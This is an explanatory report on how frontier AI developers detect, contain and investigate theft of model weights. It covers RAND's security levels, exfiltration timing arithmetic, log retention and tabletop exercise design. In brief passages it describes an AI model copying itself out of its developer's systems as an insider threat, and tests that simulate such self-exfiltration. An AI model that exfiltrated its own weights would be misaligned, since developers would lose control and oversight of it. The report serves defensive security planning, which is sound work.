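# Incident response readiness of frontier AI developers and how to assess it

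## What does it mean to be ready for weight theft?

Incident response is the work of detecting, assessing, containing, investigating and recovering from a security breach. Frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, have an unusual asset to protect: their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The cloud companies that rent computing power to developers often hold the weights too. These include neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips. For all of these companies, readiness means having demonstrated that they can notice a theft of weights, stop it in time and work out what happened, since a company can have a written plan and still be unable to carry it out.

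### What there is to steal, and who might steal it

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained in its study of weight security that weights are valuable to thieves because they condense the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, an expense that a thief avoids. To use a stolen model, the thief needs computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A stolen copy also runs outside the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions.

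Weights are nonetheless easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are discrete files that a company can gather on a few secured servers. A saved copy of a model's weights, called a checkpoint, is often terabytes in size, and RAND's analysis assumes that this makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

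RAND's five classes of attacker range from opportunistic criminals to nation-states. Employees can also steal weights, and in principle the models can too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five grades of weight protection. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as a distinct form of insider threat.

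An attacker can steal a model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place and the developer's service running. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, pointed out in 2024 that an advanced attacker can enter, copy the weights and leave without altering the file, so the developer may never find out. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had already leaked irretrievably; the press reports it cited concern Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Those leaks became news because copies circulated openly, but a state or competitor that keeps its copy private would not expose the theft in this way.

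### One response, from alert to recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard account of the stages. It is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it sorts the work into six functions: Govern, Identify and Protect for preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover for the incident itself. The 2012 revision described response as a cycle that a separate team ran through occasionally, usually finishing within a day or two. The 2025 revision replaced this model because incidents have become frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months.

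Suppose a monitoring system raises an alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday because a server that holds a checkpoint is sending far more data out of the network than usual. There are generally so many suspicious events that software has to filter them before any person looks. Staff then declare an incident when the events meet criteria they set in advance.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether an alert is serious and who must act. An analyst first checks that something has gone wrong, since an engineer may simply be moving the checkpoint to another data centre, and then estimates how severe and urgent the incident is. Nelson and colleagues call the weighing and ranking of risk at this point "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the process. They also distinguish escalation, which brings in more resources, from elevation, which brings in more senior managers. Elevation can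 slow the response in the middle of the night.

Containment means cutting off the intruder's access and stopping further loss. In a weight theft, that might mean revoking credentials or disconnecting the server. Disconnecting the server could halt a training run or a product that customers are using, so who has the authority to do it matters as much as how it is done. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down which roles may disconnect or shut down systems, to consider automating some containment, and to consider authorising their cloud providers to act on their behalf. A developer that rents its machines needs to have settled in the contract whether the provider may do so.

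Some organisations watch an attacker before acting, diverting them into an isolated environment to collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access. If a checkpoint is leaving through a channel that the diversion does not cover, the thief gets more of the file while responders wait.

Responders investigate to establish the sequence of events, the root cause and the extent of the damage. They have to examine systems beyond the one that raised the alert; otherwise they may underestimate the incident and leave the intruder active elsewhere.

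In recovery, staff rebuild systems from clean backups, change passwords and fix the vulnerability the intruder used. If the attacker was very sophisticated, they may also have to replace the hardware. They then write up what happened and what they learned. A company with good backups can recover most of what it lost in a ransomware attack, but restoring a developer's systems doesn't retrieve stolen weights, and a rival could still be running the model. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on the earlier stages of the response to limit the harm from weight theft.

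### The timing condition

Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to include performance measures in their response policy and leave the figures to them. For weight theft, the size of the file supplies a figure. The defender stops the theft only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to contain < time the thief needs,

with every clock starting when the copying starts. For a theft over a network, the right-hand side is the size of the file divided by the rate at which it leaves. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second it takes 8,000 seconds.

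| Outbound rate | 1 terabyte | 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 46 days |

In the Saturday example, suppose the delays are as follows, which are invented but ordinary. The alert fires 20 minutes after a one-terabyte copy begins. The analyst needs 40 minutes to rule out a legitimate transfer, then 45 minutes to reach a manager with the authority to disconnect the server. Disconnecting it takes another 15 minutes, so the copy runs for two hours. At 1 gigabit per second, the defenders stop the copy about 13 minutes before it finishes, and the attacker already has about 90% of the file. If the manager sleeps through the first few calls, the attacker gets all of it. In the same two hours, the attacker would get 9% of the file at 100 megabits per second and less than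 1% at 10 megabits per second.

So a company can meet the condition by responding faster or by slowing the thief down. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Its stated aim was to reach limits so low that copying the weights out before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. That is the timing condition in a developer's own words, and in 2025 it was still a goal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) pairs the same kind of limit with rapid revocation of access, which works on the other side of the inequality. (Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's systems.)

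Thiergart and colleagues go further and want hardware to enforce the cap, set low enough that the theft would take unacceptably long for the attacker even if nobody noticed it. They say their design assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. Where it isn't, they call for other controls.

The arithmetic also has limits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) demonstrates that a stolen copy can be smaller than the original, which shortens all the times in the table. And a cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

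Detection is also a matter of chance, though the inequality treats it as a fixed delay. *Aggressive Compression* uses a simple model in which a thief completes a transfer of *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the defender's chance of catching the thief on any given day. With a 5% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 9.3 days succeeds about 62% of the time. Cutting the outbound rate tenfold, to 1 megabit per second, lengthens the transfer to 93 days and reduces the thief's chance of success to less than 1%. The formula probably overstates the chance of detection because it treats each day as independent, and a monitoring system that misses the traffic one day will often miss it the next for the same reason.

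The best public figures on defenders' speed come from firms that investigate breaches across all industries. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median dwell time, the gap between an intruder's first access and discovery, was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and heard from outsiders in the rest. In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 incidents, attackers went from first access to taking data in 72 minutes. Copying one terabyte at 1 gigabit per second would take another 2.2 hours, so the whole theft would take about three and a half hours.

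A 14-day dwell time is longer than a one-terabyte transfer takes at any of the three rates in the table. A company would have to limit its total outbound traffic to about 0.76 megabits per second to make that transfer take 122 days. The comparison is rough, because an intruder spends part of the dwell time finding a way to the weights, and a frontier developer may watch its weights far more closely than an average company watches its files. But the medians also exclude intrusions that nobody ever discovered.

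### Why investigation depends on old records

Investigators reconstruct an intrusion from logs, the records that computers keep of logins, file access and network traffic. They can't create these records afterward. If a company keeps logs for 90 days and finds an intruder who has been inside for 200, it has lost the record of the first 110 days, including how the intruder got in. The theft could also have happened in that period, since transferring one terabyte at 10 megabits per second takes just over nine days.

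In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe an espionage campaign against US law firms, software providers and technology companies, which they link to China. The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. In many cases that was longer than the victim kept its logs, so the evidence of the first entry no longer existed. With 90-day retention, an investigator of an average case would have had no logs from the first 303 days. After the same campaign, Kutscher advised keeping logs well beyond 90 days and copying them to central, long-term storage, because some of the network devices the intruders favoured store very little themselves.

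A developer needs to be able to use its logs quickly as well as keep them. In many of its cases, Palo Alto Networks found afterwards that the logs had contained the evidence, but during the attack the victim's staff had to piece it together from several disconnected systems. (The company sells products meant to fix this problem, but the observation is plausible regardless.) Retention determines what investigators can learn later. How quickly staff can search and combine the records also affects the time to detect, and therefore whether the developer meets the timing condition.

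After a breach, a company may say that it "found no evidence that the intruder took model weights." This is good evidence that the weights weren't taken if the company has complete records of outbound traffic for the whole intrusion, but almost no evidence if its logs begin three months after the intruder arrived.

### Grades of evidence

An outsider who wants to know whether a developer is ready will meet evidence of very uneven quality. Nelson and colleagues name self-assessments, third-party assessments, independent audits, exercises and tests as ways to evaluate a response programme, along with lessons from real incidents, but they don't rank them as proof. A ranking follows from asking how easily an unready company could produce the same evidence. From weakest to strongest:

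| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| A company's assertion | The company will stand behind the claim in public | That the measure exists or works |
| A document, such as a response plan | Someone has assigned roles and thought through the steps | That staff know the plan or can carry it out in time |
| An audit of the document | An outsider has checked that the document exists and, if the scope allows, that staff follow it | How fast anyone responds to an attack |
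| A discussed exercise (tabletop) | Participants can work out who decides what, and where the plan has gaps | That alerts fire or tools work, because nobody touches live systems |
| A live test by a red team, people or programs authorised to attack | Whether alerts fired, who acted and how long it took | How the defence fares against attackers unlike the testers |
| Performance in a real incident | What people and systems did when it counted | That a different attacker would meet the same response |

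Only the last two rows provide the measured times that the timing condition requires. Anthropic's announcement, which describes more than 100 security controls, belongs in the first row. A public claim like this has some value because the company risks embarrassment or worse if it proves false, but it doesn't show how many minutes pass between an alert and a disconnection.

This order is a default, and the scope of a test can change it. A red team that attacks only the office network reveals less about readiness for weight theft than a well-run discussion of a stolen checkpoint would. Evidence from real incidents is also biased, because the public hears only about those that somebody detected and disclosed. OpenAI's incident of July 2026 is unusual in having a minute-by-minute public record. All six kinds of evidence become outdated as staff leave and systems change.

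The stronger kinds of evidence still lack agreed methods. Thiergart and colleagues require exfiltration tests but let each organisation decide how often to run them. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second and incident-response playbooks third among the most cost-effective projects. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh among the most important. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits, and they disclose that it could profit from these recommendations. Even so, auditors currently have no settled standard for testing a frontier developer's response.

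## What does RAND's weight-security analysis ask for?

Most discussion of weight protection starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors published through RAND in May 2024. It gave the field its list of ways to steal weights, five classes of attacker and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop one class of attacker. RAND designed the levels to fit the voluntary safety policies that developers had begun to publish, and later work on an SL5 standard takes its name from them. The levels measure the protections a company has built much more than how well its staff would respond to a theft.

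### How RAND made its estimates

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, though their conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior information-security staff. The rest were government security specialists, security experts from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also drew on academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press accounts of past attacks.

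From this material they compiled 38 methods of attack, which they call attack vectors, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- gaining difficult access to data or networks, for example by eavesdropping
- entering premises or reaching machines without permission
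- attacking suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribing staff or planting a job candidate

RAND listed an attack method if it found evidence of the method's use in a real attack. It also included methods that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said they knew from cases never made public. Readers can't check those last few, but excluding them could have left out methods used by the most capable state attackers, because many of the national-security interviewees said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

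RAND defines its attackers by what one operation can spend.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
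| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that leading cyber powers care about most |

OC stands for operational capacity. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, even though insiders have far less money and skill, because it judged that defending against either costs about the same.

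The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it is only one part of a theft. RAND showed the experts tentative scores, collected their objections and held in-person workshops. The published scores roughly represent the centre of the experts' opinions, and the experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes than about states.

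### One attack, followed through the table

RAND scores "bribes and cooperation" at 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 across its five classes of attacker. It gives an amateur or a lone professional at most a 20% chance of buying useful help inside an average company, a crime syndicate a 60 to 80% chance, and a top-priority state operation a chance above 80%.

RAND puts the defences against an attack method at the lowest security level (SL) whose attacker scores above 1 for that method. Defences against bribery therefore begin at SL3, and RAND warns that SL2 leaves out insider threats even though they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

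At SL3, the company screens anyone with access to the weights every six months and trains colleagues to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. SL3 also makes it hard for a bribed engineer to copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy, and everyday work goes through restricted interfaces. In one design RAND suggests, researchers can run any code on the weights but can take out only 1 gigabyte of results a month.

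At that rate, one engineer would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte file. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, because a thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy. That cuts the time to about eight years. But the quota applies to each account, and RAND's example allows 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all of them could remove 100 gigabytes in two months, so the company still has to monitor quota use.

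RAND adds a stricter vetting programme at SL4, modelled on the one for US nuclear-weapons personnel. At SL5, nobody may work alone with the system.

RAND's rule for assigning measures considers only the odds of a single operation, although RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise them. The bribery example doesn't show this weakness. A method that scores 1 may still work up to a fifth of the time. If each attempt independently had a 15% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Nine of the 38 methods, including planting a job candidate, score 1 for all three weaker classes of attacker and higher for at least one class of state attacker (RAND's text gives the number as eight). A developer that stops at SL3 has chosen a design that doesn't specifically address these nine.

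The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked seven methods as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks. Nevo has since warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, a $10,000 operation can now do some of what the table lists as possible only for a $1 million one, and the measures at each level protect against less than their labels suggest.

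### Detection, response and testing at each level

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has all the measures from SL1 to SL3. The table lists the main detection, response and testing measures, each at the level where RAND first asks for it.

| Level and attacker | Monitoring and detection | Response | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights and when; commercial security tools on networks and devices | A team, possibly one person, that can detect, contain and recover from a rudimentary breach | An internal search for flaws at least once a year |
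| SL2: professional opportunists | A record of every sensitive interaction that nobody can edit; control of stray copies of the weights | Detection protocols and a funded response team; qualified staff on call at all hours; reports of severe breaches to law enforcement | An outside penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in); rewards for reported flaws; phishing drills |
| SL3: crime syndicates and insiders | Staff review of sampled interactions; automatic alerts for unusual traffic; frequent searches for intruders already inside; decoys; an insider-threat programme | A security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger; at least one member with experience of state-level attacks | Continuous penetration testing; an elite outside red team with access to code and employee credentials; tests of physical security |
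| SL4: most state operations | Logs that hardware protects from editing; an alert for any communication outside known behaviour; monitoring that most employees can't see | A security team of about 100, at least ten with experience of state-level attacks; a route to outside authorities if a senior official is involved | Software and people that try to get data out of the protected system; a red team with a record against foreign intelligence services |
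| SL5: top-priority state operations | Frequent, meticulous inspection of isolated devices; supervision of everyone who uses the system | No new response procedure | A dedicated team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities |

At SL1 and SL2, general security tools monitor the company's network, and records of access to the weights are mostly useful for later investigations. Continuous monitoring of that access starts at SL3, where RAND wants software to flag jumps in the volume of outgoing data, changes in traffic patterns and unusually long connections. RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee can legitimately use, so that any access raises an alert, but notes that many experts believe such decoys don't work.

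At SL4, the system raises an alert for everything that doesn't match a short list of understood behaviours, instead of looking for traffic that seems suspicious. Staff must then explain each exception and either add it to the list or treat it as a breach. This could catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But it works only if legitimate traffic is narrow enough to describe, and RAND concedes that a company may not be able to apply it to all its systems.

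The tests also become more demanding at higher levels. At SL2, a company can hire an accredited firm for a penetration test. At SL3, the outside team gets substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's credentials, so that it can act as an insider. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers try each layer separately, and if one fails, the company must count the whole system as having failed. One of the SL4 tests places software inside the protected system that continually tries to replicate itself and contact the internet. This also roughly simulates a model trying to copy itself out, a threat that the draft SL5 standard adds to the list of insider threats.

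The requirements for incident response grow much less from level to level. "Incident response" is a heading only at SL2. At higher levels, RAND asks for a larger and more experienced security team, but the response protocols it asks of an SL5 company are essentially those it asks of an SL2 company. For guidance on those protocols, RAND cites the 2012 revision of NIST's incident guide, which NIST replaced in 2025. At SL3 and SL4, RAND also brings in outside rulebooks for government contractors and cloud providers that contain response requirements, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.

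RAND also says almost nothing about who may disconnect a server. At SL4 the security team gains a veto over network and product decisions that could weaken security, even when those decisions matter commercially. This veto over plans is useful, but it doesn't establish whether an analyst working overnight may shut down a paying customer's service.

### Meeting a level and still missing a theft

RAND describes its security levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says that judging which real systems conform to them is difficult, even controversial. It does not assign any named company to a level, and it sets no time limits for noticing an alert, deciding what it means or cutting off access.

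RAND does give figures for the other side of the timing condition, how long the thief needs. At SL4, hardware caps everything that leaves the protected system over its network connections, and RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte file, this averages roughly 13 kilobits per second, and a full copy would take 20 years. Even a thief who needed only a tenth of the file would need two years. Under such a cap, a slow team could still stop the theft, provided it noticed at some point. Some of RAND's experts thought that rate limits were extremely useful and barely inconvenienced legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to normal work.

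The team's speed matters far more below SL4, because RAND's output limits at SL3 cover only some of the routes to the weights. Suppose a developer has every measure on the SL3 list, and a crime syndicate copies one terabyte at 1 gigabit per second, as in the Saturday example, over a route with no output limit. The alert again comes after 20 minutes, but the analyst on call has other alerts to work through first. If a manager authorises the disconnection two hours after the alert, the copy will have finished about seven minutes earlier.

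An auditor checking the list the morning after the theft would find that the company met every requirement. It had anomaly detection, a funded response team and round-the-clock cover, and all of them worked. The theft wouldn't strictly contradict RAND's definition either, since an SL3 system can "likely" stop such attackers. Conversely, a developer with 15 security staff instead of two dozen would fail SL3 but might disconnect the server within ten minutes.

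RAND's tests could reveal the difference if someone timed the defenders' response. RAND specifies the red team's funding, skills and access, but doesn't ask the team to record when the defenders noticed or how long they took to act. The SL4 tests try to get data out mainly to find and close the routes that work. A developer that also logged the delay between each attempt and the resulting alert would measure its detection time with little extra work.

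RAND has made only general statements about developers' current security. In 2024 it reported that many of its experts believed organisations already had many of the measures, especially at the lower levels, and judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already" be applying the lower-level measures in their own framework. This is a guess about common practice, and a state attacker would expect to succeed against those levels.

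### What has followed

In February 2026 RAND published its *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt et al., 2026). It covers all kinds of AI systems, from design through operation, and does not focus on frontier weights. Users answer questions about a system and receive a tailored set of security controls. For detection, the tool helps them choose and rank safeguards by the risks of that system, whereas the 2024 report gives every developer at a given security level the same list. Because the advice depends on the user's own answers, an outsider can learn little from a completed assessment about whether an alarm would work.

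The second follow-up, the July 2026 study of research know-how by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is more useful on detection. It identifies 44 methods of attack and defines five "insight security levels" that build on the levels for weights. The study also tried to check its levels using a method that the 2024 report had not described. Twenty experts judged how feasible each attack was and how well defences would counter it. These judgements are still opinions, but comparing them let the researchers look for levels that were too weak or too strong.

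RAND's analysis calls for software that detects suspicious behaviour on important devices even at the lowest security level, with intrusion alerts sent to a central place for triage. The third level adds tools that look for sensitive data leaving the company and for changes in employees' behaviour, as well as monitoring of information that passes between separate research groups. At the fourth level, companies plant misinformation to help expose leaks. They also make staff take holidays and rotate duties, because irregularities can surface when the usual person is away. Several of these measures would help against an engineer bribed to steal weights. The study has a category called "threat detection, monitoring, and incident response", but the measures listed there are tools for spotting or blocking an attack, and none specifies who must act on an alert or how soon.

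Work on the highest level has moved to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre providers. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls and adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to frontier AI. It is meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which companies must plan years ahead. Response procedures, which take less time to write, are not its main focus.

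One design choice in the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* would nonetheless make response faster. It physically limits the bandwidth leaving the enclosures that hold weights, and any transfer between enclosures that exceeds the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. An engineer moving a checkpoint to another data centre would no longer send it over the network. The analyst in the Saturday example spent 40 minutes ruling out that kind of transfer, and could skip most of that work under this design. In exchange, the company would have to track disks full of weights as they moved between buildings.

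## What can a tabletop exercise test?

In a tabletop exercise, responders only talk through an invented incident. Organisations use these exercises to find out whether the people named in a response plan know their roles and agree on who decides what. For weight theft, an exercise mainly provides evidence about the time to decide, which is one term of the timing condition.

### How to build one

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) instructs planners to begin with objectives. An objective such as "Find out who can stop a training run at night, and how long the order takes" gives an observer something to record, whereas "Practise responding to a theft" is too vague to be useful.

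An exercise's objectives determine who attends. Executives attend if it concerns oversight and major decisions, and operational staff attend if it concerns procedures. Grance and colleagues recommend exercising the two groups separately at first, then together. The joint session matters most for weight theft, because an analyst may have to pass the decision to stop a run to an executive, and separate sessions don't test that handover.

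The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) offers a library of more than 100 sample scenario manuals that organisations can adapt. Its *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) sets out 14 planning steps, starting at least three months before the exercise. Players must have the authority to speak for their part of the organisation. The planners shouldn't play, since they already know the scenario.

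The scenario should be short, because Grance and colleagues found that participants often spend more time dissecting a long one than meeting the objectives. A facilitator then introduces new facts, known as injects. Each inject has a scheduled time, sender, recipient and fixed text, and staff record the actual delivery time. Grance and colleagues describe injects for more realistic drills, but injects also work in a discussion, and CISA's facilitators give players similar updates.

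An observer records the discussion using criteria the planners wrote beforehand, and notes whether it follows the written plan. Everyone reviews the exercise as soon as it ends, and the planners write an after-action report. Grance and colleagues say only that the plan's coordinator "might assign action items" afterwards. But a developer that wants to close the gaps it finds needs to give each item an owner, a deadline and some way to check that it was finished.

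### Talking about a shutdown and doing one

NIST defines a functional exercise as one in which people perform their duties in a simulated environment, in real or nearly real time. It often starts with a phone call and can last from several hours to several days. NIST uses the word "test" only for measuring whether systems work, under conditions as close to normal operation as possible. One of its examples is checking whether a chain of phone calls reaches everyone within a set time.

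A developer can combine these methods in a drill that uses real phones and accounts but a dummy checkpoint.

| Task | In a discussion | In a drill |
|---|---|---|
| Page the manager on call | Someone names the manager | The analyst pages the manager at 2 a.m. and an observer times the reply |
| Revoke an employee's access | An engineer explains the procedure | The engineer revokes a test account and an observer checks that it no longer works |
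| Disconnect a server | A manager says the team would do it | The team disconnects a server that holds a dummy file, and an observer times it |

The drill costs more than the discussion, and a mistake during the drill in the last row could interrupt a real training run. It makes sense to start with the discussion, because there is no point in timing how long the manager takes to answer the phone if nobody can name the manager.

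CISA designs its tabletops to be stress-free. Its agenda allows four hours, and its handbook encourages players to reach decisions "without time pressure". CISA's *Welcome Letter* (2020) describes the exercises as "not a test of detailed response procedures". The lack of pressure helps people admit they don't know something, but it also means the length of the discussion is a poor guide to how long a real response would take. A developer that wants even a rough estimate of how long it takes to decide has to depart from CISA's format and run the exercise against a clock.

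### A weight theft on a Friday night

In one example exercise, a developer is three weeks into a training run on rented machines. At 9.30 p.m. on a Friday, an intruder starts copying a two-terabyte checkpoint at 1 gigabit per second, and the copy will finish just before 2 a.m. The players do not know about the intrusion. They are the analyst on call, the incident lead (who runs the response), the chief security officer, an infrastructure engineer, the senior researcher in charge of the run, a lawyer, a communications manager and two people from the cloud provider. The scenario clock runs in real time until they decide whether to cut the connection.

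| Scenario time | New fact | Decision tested | Who should decide | What the observer times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 p.m. | An alert shows a checkpoint server sending an unusual amount of data to an unfamiliar address | Is this an incident? | The analyst on call | From the alert to the declaration of an incident |
| 10.10 p.m. | No transfer is on the schedule, and the engineer who moves checkpoints isn't answering | Should the team go ahead without confirmation? | The incident lead | From the first unanswered call to the decision |
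| 10.25 p.m. | The logs that show who started the transfer belong to the cloud provider, whose support desk promises a reply in four hours | Should the developer demand the logs as an emergency, and may the provider cut the connection itself? | The incident lead, with a named duty manager at the provider | From the request to a reply from someone who can release the logs |
| 10.40 p.m. | Disconnecting the server would stop the training run, and the senior researcher asks to wait until morning | Stop or continue? | The incident lead, who then informs the executives | From the objection to a clear order |
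| 11.30 p.m. | The provider's logs show that the transfer used the valid credentials of someone on the research team | Whose access should the company revoke, and who should leave the call? | The chief security officer, with legal advice | From the news to a complete list of that person's accounts and keys |
| 9.00 a.m. Saturday | The facilitator announces how much of the file left, based on when the players gave the order | Whom should the company tell, and when? | The chief executive, on the lawyer's advice | From the announcement to an agreed list of recipients |

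The analyst should be able to declare an incident without asking anyone, because a mistaken declaration does little harm. A company could also let analysts block a single connection when doing so causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. That option isn't available in this scenario, because cutting the connection stops the run. The incident lead is a better choice than the analyst to give an expensive order, and a better choice than the chief executive because someone always holds the lead role overnight.

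The incident lead should listen to the researcher, who knows what would be lost by stopping the run and may know a way to stop it that loses less. But the researcher shouldn't have a veto, because the run is their own project. Also, by the time the players learn at 11.30 p.m. that the thief may be a colleague on the researcher's team, or someone using that colleague's password, the researcher has heard everything the responders plan to do.

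The company can work out much of the 10.40 decision in advance, so that the incident lead doesn't have to argue about it on a Friday night. Say the run uses 20,000 rented chips at $2 an hour each, so a six-hour stop wastes $240,000. If a theft would cost the company $78 million, the reported price of training GPT-4, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real theft is above about 0.3%. The true loss could be much higher or lower, and a stop can also delay a launch. Even so, waiting until morning would make sense only if the alert were very unreliable.

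A exercise can easily misrepresent the cloud provider. Grance and colleagues wrote their guide for exercises within a single organisation, and in their functional exercises, staff called simulators play absent outsiders. If the developer's own employees play the provider, they will act on what they believe the contract says, so the exercise will test the developer's assumptions, which the provider may not share. CISA suggests drawing some of the planning team from key suppliers. A developer that rents its machines should also have its provider take part in the exercise.

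### Reading the observer's record

In one possible version of the evening, the analyst declares an incident after six minutes. The response plan gives authority over training runs to the "head of infrastructure", a post the company abolished in the spring. The chief security officer and the senior researcher each believe they now hold that authority. They settle the question at 11.15 p.m., 35 minutes after the researcher's objection, and order the disconnection. By then the copy has been running for 105 minutes, and about 39% of the file has been copied.

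If the plan had named the incident lead, who gave the order within five minutes of the objection, the figure would have been 28%. The half-hour comes entirely from an out-of-date line in the plan, which an auditor could easily have missed because the plan does name someone.

The 39% figure is also based on everyone already being present and the order taking effect at once. The company checks this with a drill on a later Friday. It takes 40 minutes to reach the chief security officer by phone and another 50 for the provider to disconnect a test server. With those delays added, the copying runs for three and a quarter hours and the intruder gets 73% of the file. The players could not have discovered these delays through discussion alone.

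The follow-up list might look like this:

| Gap | Action | Owner | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan gives authority to a post that no longer exists | Authorise the incident lead to stop a run | Chief security officer | In the next drill, the incident lead orders a disconnection without seeking approval |
| The provider holds the only logs | Send copies to the developer's own storage as the provider records them | Infrastructure engineer | An analyst finds a test transfer without contacting the provider |
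| The provider takes 50 minutes to act | Agree emergency contacts and a time limit in the contract | Lawyer | A timed request on a weekend night |

A list like this with its proofs attached gives an outsider much better evidence than a statement that the company held an exercise, because a company can hold one every year and find the same gap each time. NIST also recommends a new exercise after organisational changes, which could mean several a year at a fast-growing developer.

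### The CISA exercises of 2024

In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The companies included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir, Scale AI and several security firms. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. CISA didn't name Anthropic, Google or any neocloud as participants, but it said that "other leading technology firms" attended.

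The participants worked through an attack on an AI-enabled system and discussed how their organisations would share information and coordinate. CISA published the scenario document they used, although Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported that CISA had not disclosed the simulated incident. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from the US water sector's security information-sharing centre, pointed readers to the document.

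A second exercise later that year included companies that use AI in the critical infrastructure they run. They and the AI companies tested a draft playbook for cooperating on AI security incidents. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025 as a voluntary guide to sharing information between companies and government about such incidents.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency's web page on both events, lists their objectives and links to the first scenario. One objective was to examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages. The page gives no decision times, list of gaps, or after-action report. An outsider can therefore learn that OpenAI and Microsoft took part, but not how well they did.

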